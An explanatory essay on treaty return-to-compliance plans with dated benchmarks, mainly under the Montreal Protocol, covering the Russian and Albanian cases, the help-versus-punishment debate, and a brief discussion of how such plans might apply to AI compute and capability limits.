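# Compliance action plans with dated benchmarks as remedies for treaty shortfalls, and their use for AI limits

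## What a return-to-compliance plan is

A return-to-compliance plan is an agreed schedule of dated steps by which a state that has missed a treaty obligation returns to compliance. The plan leaves the obligation unchanged. The other parties agree only to the pace of the return, and they hold penalties in reserve while the state keeps to the schedule.

Most of the practice comes from two environmental treaties. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Its members call a return-to-compliance plan a "plan of action" and write it into a decision of the Meeting of the Parties, the yearly assembly of all members. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions. A country that exceeded its limit had to submit a compliance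 action plan to the enforcement branch, the part of the treaty's Compliance Committee that could declare a breach and apply consequences.

### A limit of 100 and a use of 160

Suppose a treaty allows each member to use 100 units of some substance a year, and one member reports that it used 160 last year. The others could insist on 100 at once, or they could ask how fast the member can realistically come down and settle on 140 this year, 120 next year and 100 the year after. Each of these numbers is a benchmark, meaning a dated, measurable step that outsiders can check against the member's data. If the member reports 138 in the first year, it is on course, although it is still 38 over the treaty limit. If it reports 150, it has broken the plan as well as the treaty.

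Agreeing to such a plan has a price. After the 60 units of excess that started the case, the member uses another 40 above the limit and then another 20, so the others have accepted 60 further units that the treaty forbids. Nothing in the plan obliges the member to make them up later. (A treaty can require that, and Kyoto's rules did, by deducting the excess from the country's next allowance with a surcharge.)

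The limit may also fall while the plan is running. If the invented treaty cuts everyone's limit to 50 in the third year, a member that reaches 100 on schedule is then at double its limit, and the plan needs either steeper steps or more years. This is normal under the Montreal Protocol, where the limits on most substances fall in stages to zero.

### What the two treaties limit

Governments under the Montreal Protocol limit both the production and the consumption of listed chemicals. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country that makes 50 tonnes, imports 30 and exports 20 has consumed 60, even if all 60 are sitting in a warehouse. This lets a government calculate consumption from factory and customs records without surveying the equipment that uses the chemicals. Production excludes recycled material and any amounts that the country destroys by approved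 methods or uses up as raw material for other chemicals.

Chemicals differ greatly in how much ozone they destroy, so the parties count them in ODP-tonnes, which are tonnes weighted by ozone-depleting potential. CFC-11, one of the original spray-can and foam gases, has a weight of 1. HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, has a weight of 0.055, so 100 tonnes of it count as 5.5 ODP-tonnes. It is one of the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry adopted as a stopgap. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the newest group on the list, do not harm ozone but warm the climate strongly, so the parties count them in CO2-equivalent tonnes, the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

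Each year's limit, which the parties call a control measure, is a percentage of the country's baseline, meaning its own consumption or production over a past reference period. For CFCs in developing countries, the baseline was the average of 1995 to 1997. A country with a baseline of 1,000 ODP-tonnes was limited to 500 in 2005, 150 in 2007 and zero in 2010. The reference years vary by chemical. For the pesticide methyl bromide, the *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* set the baseline for developing countries at the average of 1995 to 1998. Developing countries, known as Article 5 parties after the treaty article that covers them, have later deadlines than rich countries and access to a Multilateral Fund that pays for much of their conversion away from these chemicals.

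Every later limit is a fraction of the baseline, so an error in the baseline affects all of them. In 2026, Belize found that its officials had applied the wrong unit conversions to its HFC imports. It had reported 1,137,903 CO2-equivalent tonnes for 2021, but the figure should have been 112,035. It asked for a baseline 67 per cent lower, which would also tighten its limits.

Kyoto's limits covered several years at a time. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in the base year, usually 1990, and had a target of 92 per cent received a budget of 460 million tonnes for the five years from 2008 to 2012. It could emit more in one year and less in another, and it could buy allowances from countries that had some to spare, so a single year of high emissions was not a breach. It became clear whether the country had kept within its budget only after the period had closed and reviewers had checked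 the final inventories. A Kyoto plan for an exceeded budget could therefore only concern the next budget, whereas a Montreal plan can correct a country's course from one year to the next.

### The parts of a plan

The Montreal plans have a standard form that comes more from custom than from law. The non-compliance procedure has only 16 paragraphs, and none of them mentions a plan of action or a benchmark. The Implementation Committee, which has ten member parties, reviews breaches and recommends decisions to the Meeting of the Parties. It relies to a considerable extent on custom and precedent, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Primer for Members* (2024). The cases it handles are exceptions, and almost all parties have met their first HFC targets, according to the Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

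Two recent draft decisions contain every part of a return-to-compliance plan. The Implementation Committee proposed them in July 2026, one for Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, a small Caribbean state, and one for Israel, and forwarded them to the Meeting of the Parties due that November. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026) includes both in an annex.

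A plan starts from a finding that a country's reported figure for a given year exceeded its limit. Saint Vincent consumed 45,975 CO2-equivalent tonnes of HFCs in 2024 against a limit of 25,280, which equals only about 18 tonnes of HFC-134a, the usual refrigerant in car air conditioners of the past few decades. Israel consumed 4.33 ODP-tonnes of HCFCs in the same year against a limit of 1.6. Countries report nearly all such figures themselves, including these two, and some apparent breaches disappear when officials recheck their records. Zambia resolved its apparent breach for 2024 by showing that it had counted refrigerant blends twice, once as blends and once as their ingredients. Mali reported more than four times its HFC limit, and the parties allowed it to submit either evidence that its baseline was too low or a plan.

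An explanation of causes comes next. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998) sets out the procedure, under which the Committee looks for causes with a view to "an amicable solution". The cause also affects what the plan should contain. Israel attributed its excess to the war that began in 2023. An emergency order that November had lifted import limits for defence and medical uses that still depended on old cooling systems. In Saint Vincent, the cause was rising demand for air conditioning in a tourist economy. Israel's problem goes away when the emergency order lapses, but Saint Vincent's will get worse unless the government acts.

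The benchmarks come next, and the two cases show that they can differ greatly from the regular steps of 140, 120 and 100. Saint Vincent first proposed to return to compliance by 2035. The Committee and the Meeting of the Parties both found that unacceptably long, so the country came back with a maximum of 36,002 tonnes in 2026 and the normal treaty limit from 2027. In the meantime, it had already reported 17,599 tonnes for 2025, well inside the limit, after restricting imports so severely that repair firms could not meet demand. The government then loosened the quota. The 2026 benchmark therefore allows a country that had complied the year before to rise to 42 per cent above the treaty limit. One can read this as permission to break the limit a second time, or as a sensible correction, since a cut that leaves cooling equipment unserviced may not last. The Committee took the second view.

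Israel submitted its plan on 30 March 2026, promising to consume no more than 1.645 ODP-tonnes in 2025, a year that had already ended. Its actual consumption that year had been 0.47 ODP-tonnes. The plan recorded a return to compliance that had already happened, so it would be a mistake to credit the plan with causing it.

A plan also includes supporting policies. Governments consume little refrigerant themselves, so a promise to cut national consumption is worth little unless they can make importers, repair shops and hospitals cut theirs. Saint Vincent committed to strengthening its licensing and import quotas by 2027, training and certifying technicians, and banning or gradually reducing imports of equipment that uses the most warming gases. Israel committed to resuming enforcement of its import quota, buying military equipment with uncontrolled refrigerants where feasible, and running its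 remaining old systems on recycled gas.

The parties check the benchmarks against data that countries report after each calendar year ends, so they will learn only in 2027 whether Saint Vincent kept to its 2026 figure. They cannot check a benchmark if the country does not report. Kazakhstan has had a plan since 2017, with commitments up to 2030. By July 2026 it had not sent its figures for 2025, so the Committee could not establish whether it had met that year's commitments.

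The last part of the plan covers what happens after a missed step. The parties keep an indicative list of three measures: assistance (A), cautions (B), and suspension of rights and privileges under the treaty (C). Both drafts draw on all three. While the country meets its commitments, the other parties are to treat it like a party in good standing, and it continues to receive help. That help can be substantial for a small state, and the Multilateral Fund has approved $2,124,493 for Saint Vincent over the years. The passage on continuing international assistance also appears in the Israeli draft, although Israel is not an Article 5 party, which suggests that the drafters were working from a template. If a country fails to return to compliance, the other parties will consider measures under item C, which may include stopping exports of the chemical to it. They first took that step in November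 2025, against North Korea.

### Extensions, fines and amendments

A return-to-compliance plan differs from a deadline extension, which changes the limit itself. If the members of the invented treaty allow 160 this year, the member that used 160 has complied and doesn't have to explain itself or list its policies. Extensions also tend to cover a whole class of countries. In 2024, the Montreal parties discussed a possible compliance deferral for the group of developing countries with the latest HFC deadlines, which IISD, an institute that reports on environmental negotiations, linked to their access to climate-friendly cooling equipment. Under a plan, the limit stays at 100, and the country over it is supervised as an exception. But a plan that runs long enough is effectively an extension for one country, and the refusal of Saint Vincent's 2035 date makes most sense as an attempt to prevent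 that.

A fine charges a state for its excess use but doesn't require it to use less, so a rich enough state could pay every year and stay at 160. The Montreal parties' indicative list includes no fines.

A return-to-compliance plan concerns one country and needs no ratification, whereas an amendment changes the rules for every state that ratifies it. The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which brought HFCs under the Montreal Protocol, had 176 ratifications among the 198 parties by November 2026, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*, and it does not bind the other 22. The Montreal parties can also tighten the schedule for chemicals already on the list by adjustment, which does not require each state to ratify. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2003) lists adjustments separately from amendments.

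### Two kinds of limit on AI

Proposals for treaties on artificial intelligence mostly use two kinds of limit. One is a training-compute threshold, which caps the amount of calculation that may go into making a single AI model. Developers train a model by having computers adjust its internal numbers, called weights, over a very large number of arithmetic operations. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the total number of these operations, and depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they are and how long they run. Because chips differ, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing speed. One H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. Ten thousand of them, kept busy 40 per cent of the time, would reach a hypothetical cap of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. Like the ozone limits,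 this kind of limit is a number that a state can exceed by a measurable amount, such as 60 per cent.

A capability threshold limits what a model can do in tests, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it. A treaty might, for example, forbid any model that can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. Such a limit addresses the danger more directly than a limit on computing power, but it is harder to measure. A model that fails a test under one set of instructions may pass it under better ones, so the result depends partly on the skill and patience of the testers. Even the developer may not discover a breach until training has finished. It is also unclear what a benchmark of 140 would mean for a model that either can or cannot do the forbidden task.

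As of late 2026, no treaty in force imposes either kind of limit. Any argument about plans for AI breaches therefore has to draw on draft treaties, arms control and arithmetic, and the main evidence of how such plans work in practice comes from the record of environmental treaties.

A dated path back to compliance suits some breaches better than others. For ozone, the case for such a plan is fairly easy to make, because the harm builds up slowly and roughly in proportion to the excess, and a country that stops importing a refrigerant stops adding to the damage. A state that has trained a forbidden AI model can promise smaller training runs for next year and the year after, and keep that promise, but anyone with a copy of the weights can still use the model it has already made.

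## The ozone treaty's first plans, 1990 to 2002

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, they had not agreed on how to deal with a member that broke it. The United States had proposed an elaborate procedure near the end of the negotiations, but some European delegates took it for an attempt to clutter the agenda. With little time left, the negotiators settled for one short article that left the matter to the members' first meeting. *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) traces what followed, using the Implementation Committee's reports and interviews with people who had designed and run the system. It was the first independent assessment of the system, and it ends in December 1995, just as the first serious cases reached the Committee.

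### Who starts a case and who decides it

A group of legal experts under Patrick Széll drafted an interim procedure, which the Meeting of the Parties adopted in 1990 together with an Implementation Committee of five members. Norway and some others thought it too weak, so the group resumed work, and in 1992 the parties adopted a fuller version with a Committee of ten. This was still milder than Norway had hoped. Some developing countries, mainly in Latin America, distrusted a strict process. The United States had also become less supportive, because it regarded its payments to the Multilateral Fund as voluntary and did not want to risk being found in breach over them. In 1998 the parties added an instruction that the Committee look for the causes of each breach, but left the rest of the text largely unchanged.

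A case can begin in three ways. A party that has doubts about another party's conduct can write to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent office, and must attach supporting information. The Secretariat passes the complaint on within two weeks, and the accused state normally has three months to reply. The Secretariat can also raise a possible breach that it notices in the data, after asking the state to explain. A party can report itself if it concludes that it cannot comply despite its "best, bona fide efforts", and it must then describe the circumstances it considers responsible. By the end of 1995, no party had formally accused another, and the Secretariat had never formally used its power to raise a possible breach.

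To seek an "amicable solution", the Committee can gather information inside the country if the government invites it. Its recommendations do not bind the Meeting of the Parties, but in the years Victor studied, the Meeting never departed substantially from one. Committee members represent their governments, and a state whose case is under discussion may speak but may not help write or adopt the recommendation. Environmental groups do not attend. One asked to in June 1995, and the Committee refused because delegates might discuss confidential information.

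In 1992 the parties also adopted the indicative list of assistance (A), cautions (B) and suspensions (C). Assistance can mean money, technology, training or help with collecting data. Suspensions can cover rights concerning production, consumption, trade, technology transfer and funding, with or without a time limit. No rule matches a type of breach to a measure, and nothing in the list requires the parties to try A and B before C, though Russia soon took the opposite view. Victor thought the list had not affected any government's behaviour and never would.

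### Missing statistics, 1990 to 1995

For its first five years, the Committee dealt mostly with governments that had not reported their data. In 1994, 51 developing countries were late in submitting baseline data. Victor counted the lines on each topic in the Committee's first twelve reports. Most concerned data, but from 1993 a growing share concerned particular countries and, later, breaches of the treaty's limits.

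The Committee's main tool was to invite countries to come and explain themselves. It invited nine persistent non-reporters in 1993 and seven in 1994, and half of the sixteen brought their figures or sent them shortly before the meeting. These successes were easy, since reporting data takes little work once someone is assigned to it. For many developing countries, the Fund's money for data collection mattered more than the Committee's questions.

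In 1994 the parties agreed to cut off Fund money to countries that still had no baseline data a year after the Fund approved their national programmes. When Mauritania still sent no data, the Committee recommended withdrawing its status as an Article 5 party, which would have ended its access to both the money and the later deadlines. Mauritania sent the data within days, before the Meeting of the Parties could vote. Victor concluded from such cases that the Committee's cooperative approach worked better when backed by a threat.

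During the same years the Committee made clear that it would not adapt the treaty to a member's circumstances. Poland asked to import more CFCs than its limits allowed in 1994 and 1995, because its suppliers in the European Community were closing down, and the Committee refused.

### Five countries report themselves

Developed countries had to end nearly all production and consumption of CFCs and two related solvents by 1 January 1996. The deadline applied to Russia because the Soviet Union had joined the treaty in 1988 as a developed country. Russia itself took on the stricter limits of the 1990 London Amendment on 13 January 1992, within weeks of the Soviet Union's end. It was among the world's largest producers of ozone-depleting substances, and its output peaked at 118,000 tonnes in 1990, according to the World Bank's *Ozone Depleting Substance Consumption Phase-Out Project* (1999).

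Russia stayed within its limits through 1995, but its own minister attributed this to the collapse of industry, and its factories had not converted. *Compliance and Transition* (Werksman 1996) traces the case through the treaty's institutions. Russia first warned the other parties in October 1994 that it expected to miss the deadline. In May 1995 it joined Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine in a statement that repeated the warning and asked for special treatment, which for Russia meant up to five more years.

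The five countries wanted the Meeting of the Parties to settle their joint statement as a political request. The Committee instead classified it as a self-report under the non-compliance procedure, although none of them had called it that. Russia did not protest and sent delegates to the hearings. The Committee also split the joint request into separate cases. It left Poland and Bulgaria for later review because they seemed able to comply in 1996 after all. It told Belarus, Russia and Ukraine to submit plans for reaching compliance, then found all three plans inadequate.

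It wanted Russia to give evidence of a political commitment to the phase-out and to explain how the measures for each industry would be funded and run, and how the government would enforce its trade rules. Before approving anything, it demanded the baseline statistics, even if only estimates, that it had requested in vain for years. Russia now supplied them.

Russia argued that the Soviet Union, not Russia, had ratified the original Protocol. It also claimed that the Soviet collapse was a case of force majeure, an event beyond a state's control that excuses it from performing a treaty, and that newer environmental treaties gave countries in economic transition more leeway. Werksman pointed out that Russia had ratified the London Amendment, which weakens the first argument considerably. Neither the Committee nor the parties ruled on the other two, which he took as an appeal to sympathy. Russia's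 complaint about fairness was stronger. As a developed country, it was supposed to pay into the Multilateral Fund, and it was more than $54 million behind. Yet by some calculations its income per head was lower than that of Brazil, which could draw on the fund.

The Committee replied to the request for more time that nothing in the Protocol allowed it to extend one member's deadline. The treaty's technical advisers expected a delay of up to four years unless Russia received financial help. They conceded that doing nothing might end the use of these chemicals sooner by bankrupting the companies that depended on them, but said that thousands of people across the region would lose their jobs.

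In December 1995 the Meeting of the Parties kept the deadline but accepted a gradual, supervised phase-out, with annual progress reports measured against a schedule Russia had submitted. This was in substance a return-to-compliance plan, though the decision itself contained no dates or quantities for the phase-out.

### Russia's objection to trade limits

Russia was the only large CFC producer in the former Soviet Union and supplied at least twenty neighbouring countries. It also planned to recycle old chemicals and sell them abroad for hard currency. Much of its output was already crossing borders illegally. Werksman cites an estimate that smuggled imports into the European Union from Russia and Estonia in 1994 equalled the amount the EU could legally manufacture that year.

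The Committee proposed that Russia export only to the industrialised members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, the loose association of former Soviet republics. Belarus and Ukraine, which made none of the chemicals, agreed to stop exporting them. Some developing countries wanted a stricter ban that would also keep Russia out of their markets, where some of them were selling the same chemicals. In the compromise, the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18*, the parties "allow" Russia to export to the industrialised members of the Commonwealth and require it to prevent resale from there to anyone else. The decision does not mention exports to the rest of the world, so it was unclear whether the parties had forbidden them.

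Russia still objected strongly. It argued that the parties had to follow the indicative list in order, trying assistance and cautions before trade measures, and it demanded a vote. The Secretariat replied that, by established practice, a decision with a single objector passed by consensus and the meeting's report recorded the objection. The parties had done this only once before, when Japan had reservations about giving the Multilateral Fund legal personality. A state under review therefore could not veto the measures in its own case.

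Russia could also have argued, but did not, that it had not yet broken the treaty when the parties restricted its trade in December 1995. The parties themselves noted that it was still within its limits. Werksman reasoned that any ban would have to rest on item C of the indicative list, but the parties did not invoke that item, and they did not openly suspend a member's trading rights until thirty years later. Russia nevertheless reported in February 1996 that it was restricting exports to developing countries and licensing sales to its neighbours to prevent resale.

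### Money on the Committee's approval

The treaty did not class any of the five countries as developing, so they could not use the Multilateral Fund. They turned to the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund run by the World Bank and two United Nations agencies. The GEF would pay for ozone projects in a country under the non-compliance procedure only if the Implementation Committee endorsed them. In 1995 the parties also decided that if any question arose about Russia's reports or actions, payment was to depend on Russia settling it with the Committee. They wrote the same clause into the decisions on Belarus and Ukraine.

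The Committee could only recommend, but it now had a say in whether millions of dollars reached these countries. Victor observed that none of the five had reported itself entirely voluntarily, since the GEF wanted the Committee to approve the plans of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine before it funded more projects there. The Committee told Lithuania, which had also asked for a five-year delay, that it would get no GEF funding unless it ratified the London Amendment.

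The GEF paid Russia in stages. In May 1995 it accepted a first group of projects worth $8.6 million, mostly for switching spray cans from CFCs to other propellants, on the understanding that Russia would present its phase-out programme to the parties. Developing countries then objected that the eastern European projects could use up the GEF's money while the same governments were failing to pay into the Multilateral Fund, and the GEF froze further approvals. In early 1996 the Committee recommended that funders look favourably on the next projects but tied later ones to more information from Russia. The GEF approved the next instalment on condition that the Ozone Secretariat confirmed it had received satisfactory answers from Russia.

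In late 1996, the parties found Russia in breach for that year and kept the condition on funding, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VIII/25*. They also told Russia to meet more of its needs from recycled chemicals and to report the supplier, recipient and terms of delivery for every import and export.

Other former Eastern-bloc states followed. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Non-compliance by individual parties* lists decisions on the Czech Republic, Latvia and Lithuania from 1996, on Azerbaijan, Estonia and Uzbekistan from 1998, and on Turkmenistan from 1999. Until 2001, every listed decision concerned a formerly communist country in Europe or Central Asia. The first developing countries outside the region appeared on the list that year.

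### Benchmarks, missed benchmarks and closure

In 1998 the parties set dated benchmarks for Russia in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26*. Russia had consumed 13,955 ODP-tonnes of the forbidden substances in 1996, when its limit was zero. Its consumption of the main CFCs had dropped from 20,990 to 12,345 ODP-tonnes within a year, and the benchmarks limited it to 6,280 in 1999. They also set a ceiling of 960 ODP-tonnes that year for halons, which are fire-extinguishing chemicals. By 1 June 2000, Russia had to stop producing CFCs and halons, and stop consuming them and the other older substances on the treaty's list.

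The decision on Russia combined all three items of the indicative list, two years after Victor had dismissed the list. Its terms were much the same as those of the 2026 drafts for Saint Vincent and Israel. Russia would keep its good standing and its assistance as long as it met its commitments and its consumption fell, and the parties threatened to apply item C if it failed. They later reused this formula in the standard plan for developing countries.

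Some of the earlier benchmarks had required very little. Russia's 1995 programme allowed it to produce 28,000 ODP-tonnes of CFCs in 1996, and it produced 16,770. The parties recorded this as progress, but a limit so far above actual output can hardly have restrained the factories.

Neither the GEF projects nor the Committee's reviews gave factory owners a reason to stop production. According to the World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004), Russian companies put off converting their equipment as long as cheap CFCs were available, and the chemical plants went on producing CFCs as long as those companies were buying. The Bank therefore collected money from donor governments to pay the plants to close permanently. The scheme, called the Special Initiative, had a budget of $27 million, including $8.5 million from the GEF, and covered seven enterprises from St Petersburg to the Altai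 region in Siberia. The enterprises would receive 30 per cent of the money once all of them had signed and the remaining 70 per cent after independent inspectors verified that every plant had closed permanently.

Production in the meantime did not fall steadily towards zero:

| Year | Russian production | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 118,000 tonnes | World Bank, 1999 report |
| 1992 | 74,513 ODP-tonnes | World Bank, 2004 report |
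| 1996 | 16,770 ODP-tonnes (main CFCs only) | UNEP Ozone Secretariat |
| 1998 | 14,196 ODP-tonnes | World Bank, 2004 report |
| 1999 | 18,778 ODP-tonnes | World Bank, 2004 report |
| 2000 | 28,975 ODP-tonnes | World Bank, 2004 report |

The Bank's earlier report gives 12,070 tonnes for 1998. The difference may come from weighting, since one tonne of halon counts as three to ten ODP-tonnes, but both figures lead to the same conclusion. Russia's output doubled between 1998 and 2000, when it was supposed to be closing its plants. There are two possible explanations, both guesses. Plants may have been building up stocks before the ban. Exports may also have risen because the rouble fell from about 6 to about 20 to the dollar during 1998, which made Russian chemicals cheaper for foreign buyers, although Russia halted exports in March 2000.

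Russia missed its 1999 and 2000 benchmarks for both production and consumption. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIII/17*, from 2001, records this and dates the closure of Russia's CFC production to 20 December 2000, more than six months after the benchmark. The parties cited two Russian government letters as confirmation, but these were written in October and on 9 December, before the closure, and could only announce it. Stronger evidence came later, when the plants received their money after inspectors had confirmed the closure, as the environmental news service edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances* reported. The World Bank was to monitor the sites for another five years. Russia's figures for 2001 showed no production or consumption of any of the older substances, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIV/35*. The parties commended Russia in that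 decision and imposed no penalty for the missed benchmarks.

Russia had asked in 1995 for up to five more years and took almost exactly five. The other parties never granted the extension. They kept Russia formally in breach, and Russia had to report every year, limit its exports and satisfy the Committee to keep the funding. GEF projects and the closure scheme together cost a little over $70 million.

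The reported results were somewhat better than the actual ones. The World Bank used the output of 2000 to calculate how much production its scheme had ended. The GEF Independent Evaluation Office credits GEF support with phasing out nearly 29,000 ODP-tonnes of Russian production capacity, almost the same as the Bank's figure. Measured against 1998, the figure would be half as large. The Bank also acknowledged that part of the decline in consumption came from the restructuring of Russian industry, as many of the large users it had meant to convert were no longer viable.

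### Help or punishment

While the Committee was dealing with Russia, American scholars were debating whether treaties need penalties. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two lawyers with government experience, argued that treaties mostly do not. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests and rarely sign one they intend to break. When they fall short, it is usually because the rules are unclear, the state lacks the money or administration to carry them out, or the change takes time. Penalties remove none of these causes. Sanctions are also expensive for the states that impose them, and in practice only powerful states can impose them. The Chayeses recommended reporting, review, technical help and persistent demands for explanation. They thought these would usually be enough, because a modern state depends on its standing in a dense network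 of agreements and cannot risk becoming an outcast.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, three political scientists, answered the Chayeses in a 1996 article, "Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?" They accepted that most states comply with most treaties, but asked how much those treaties demand. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. If a treaty barely changes what states do, nobody gains by cheating, and compliance is high without any enforcement. The gain from cheating grows with the treaty's depth, so the expected penalty must grow too. Suppose a state saves 10 by ignoring a mild limit and 100 by ignoring a strict one, and expects other states to react half the time. To deter it, their reaction must cost it more than 20 in the first case and more than 200 in the second. On this view, the Chayeses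 had generalised from shallow treaties, and their advice would fail where cooperation mattered most.

Russia's record up to 1995 supports the argument of Downs and his colleagues. Russia met every limit on production and consumption, but this is little evidence of the treaty's effect, because the economy had shrunk faster than the limits. Russia fell into breach in the first year the treaty required a real sacrifice.

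The reasons for that breach fit the Chayeses' account better, though not in every respect. Incapacity contributed to the breach, but unclear rules did not, as a limit of zero is hard to misread. Russia had announced the problem more than a year ahead and never falsely claimed to comply. As one environment agency after another shrank and withdrew, consultants paid from the GEF project had to keep up the country's regulatory work and its reporting under the treaty. A fine would not have restored the government's ability to do this work. The World Bank rated the project's outcome satisfactory but the Russian government's performance unsatisfactory.

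Some of the apparent incapacity, however, was a matter of incentives. For years Russia answered requests for baseline data by saying that it had difficulties, but it found the data when approval of its plan depended on them. The seven enterprises needed no new technology to close their chemical plants, and kept them open because they were making money. Downs and his colleagues had the better diagnosis of this problem, but payment on delivery got the plants closed. Russia missed its 1999 and 2000 benchmarks despite the formal threat of item C, which the parties did not carry out.

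To a factory director counting on the money, a withheld payment is much like a punishment, but the difference is considerable for everyone else because the complying states pay the state that broke the rules. Developing countries raised essentially this objection at the GEF. A state that expects such payments also has less reason to comply early, and Russia's last two years of production suggest that the payments did not reduce output before closure.

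The treaty's own penalties did matter in one way. Parties may not trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so Russia would have lost its foreign markets by leaving. Werksman noted that this made withdrawal unattractive, and because Russia stayed, the others could bargain with it. Széll, who had chaired the drafting group, thought the procedure was mild because the treaty's limits were strict. Governments that were unsure whether they could meet the limits resisted strict supervision. Downs and his colleagues recommend the reverse, with the strongest enforcement for the deepest commitments.

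Russia is a single case in which help and pressure came together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Judging by the sequence of events, I think lack of capacity explains much of why Russia missed the deadline, and conditional money explains most of why its plants eventually closed. The money's effect depended on the Russian government and the plant owners wanting it, and on inspectors having only seven enterprises to check.

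## Plans for developing countries, 2000 to 2010

Russia's plan came out of years of bargaining with one large producer, whereas the cases that followed were numerous and mostly small. From July 1999 developing countries had to hold their CFC consumption at the baseline, and other limits soon followed. By the end of 2003 the parties had adopted decisions on more than twenty developing countries, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's list. The Implementation Committee therefore worked out a routine. At a one-day meeting in July 2005 it had 25 existing plans of action to check, the Ozone Secretariat reported, and it approved the uncontroversial recommendations as a block to leave time for the difficult ones.

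Albania went through every step of this process. It joined the treaty in October 1999, three months after the freeze began. It made no CFCs, so its consumption was what it imported.

### From the data report to the decision

By 30 September each year, each government must report to the Secretariat how much of every listed substance it produced, imported and exported in the previous year. Missing data, which had occupied the Committee in the early 1990s, were no longer much of a problem. By September 2009 no party owed figures for any year from 1986 to 2007, according to *Information provided by Parties in accordance with Article 7* (2009), a report by the Secretariat, which is part of the United Nations Environment Programme.

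The Secretariat's staff calculate consumption from these figures and compare it with the limit. Albania consumed 40.3, 40.1 and 41.9 ODP-tonnes of CFCs in 1995, 1996 and 1997, according to IndexMundi's *Consumption of ozone-depleting CFCs in ODP metric tons*, which republishes United Nations statistics. The average, 40.8, became its baseline. Consumption then rose every year, to 61.9 in 2000 and 68.8 in 2001. The freeze at first applied to July-to-June periods, not calendar years, so the parties judged Albania on the 58 ODP-tonnes it consumed between July 2000 and June 2001, about 40 per cent over the limit.

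When a figure is too high, the Secretariat writes to the government, which normally has three months to reply. Many cases end with the reply, because the treaty has exemptions that the raw totals do not show. Australia, for example, consumed 14.8 ODP-tonnes of methyl bromide in 2008, when its limit was zero, but the parties had exempted that amount for uses they considered critical. In the review of the 2004 data, the European Community, Japan, France, Greece and the United States gave explanations that took them off the list of suspected breaches. According to the Ozone Secretariat, that left four states with industrialised-country limits and thirteen developing countries, and two of the thirteen still had clarifications to send.

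A government gains nothing by ignoring the Committee's request for an explanation. In July 2004, the Committee gave Guinea-Bissau and Palau, which had both reported CFC consumption above the freeze, until 30 September to explain the excess. It also invited them to propose a plan and drafted a decision for the Meeting of the Parties to adopt if they did not reply. In the draft, which is included in UNEP's collection of the Committee's recommendations, the parties presume a breach in the absence of further clarification. Guinea-Bissau received a decision of its own that year. Palau is not on the list of decisions about individual countries, presumably because it explained its figure.

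Albania had no explanation that accounted for its excess CFC consumption. In late 2002, the Meeting of the Parties found Albania in breach and asked it for a plan with dated benchmarks in UNEP's *Decision XIV/18*. The parties also suggested measures for the plan, including import quotas and a ban on importing equipment that runs on CFCs. Albania sent a plan, which the next Meeting recorded a year later in UNEP's *Decision XV/26*.

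By then almost two and a half years had passed since the end of the period in which Albania broke the limit. Such delays are normal under this procedure. The data can arrive nine months after the year ends, and the Meeting, which takes place once a year, usually requests a plan at one session and accepts it at another. As a result, the first ceiling in Albania's plan applied to 2003, a year that was nearly over.

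### The clauses of the Albanian decision

The core of the decision is a list of maximum amounts, starting from the 69 ODP-tonnes that Albania consumed in 2001. The table compares them, in ODP-tonnes, with the treaty's limits for Albania, which fell to half of its baseline in 2005 and to 15 per cent in 2007.

| Year | Treaty limit | Ceiling in Albania's plan | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 40.8 | 68.0 | +27.2 |
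| 2004 | 40.8 | 61.2 | +20.4 |
| 2005 | 20.4 | 36.2 | +15.8 |
| 2006 | 20.4 | 15.2 | −5.2 |
| 2007 | 6.1 | 6.2 | +0.1 |
| 2008 | 6.1 | 2.2 | −3.9 |
| 2009 | 6.1 | 0 | −6.1 |

(The tiny excess in 2007 comes from rounding the baseline up to 41.) If Albania had used every tonne in the plan, it would have exceeded the treaty limits by about 63 ODP-tonnes in the first three years, then made up about 15 by staying below the limit and ending CFC consumption a year early. The parties were prepared to accept roughly 48 ODP-tonnes of extra consumption, about a third more than the treaty allowed over the seven years.

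The parties did not formally permit Albania to exceed the treaty's limit. They "note with appreciation" that Albania has submitted a plan and committed itself to these amounts, and they add that the measures should enable it to return to compliance by 2006. Any year above the limit would still have been a breach, but the other parties had agreed not to act on it.

In return, Albania promised two policies by 2004. The first was a licensing system for imports and exports, with quotas. Under such a system, importers need a permit for each shipment, and the government issues permits only up to the year's ceiling, so the national limit applies to individual firms. The second was a ban on importing equipment that uses ozone-depleting substances. An old refrigerator needs refilling for as long as it runs, so each one imported adds to the demand for CFCs in later years, when the ceilings are lower.

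Under the clause on good standing, the other parties should treat Albania "in the same manner as a Party in good standing" to the degree that it is "working towards and meeting the specific Protocol control measures". A small importer can therefore keep receiving money from the Multilateral Fund and buying CFCs from other parties while it is over the limit.

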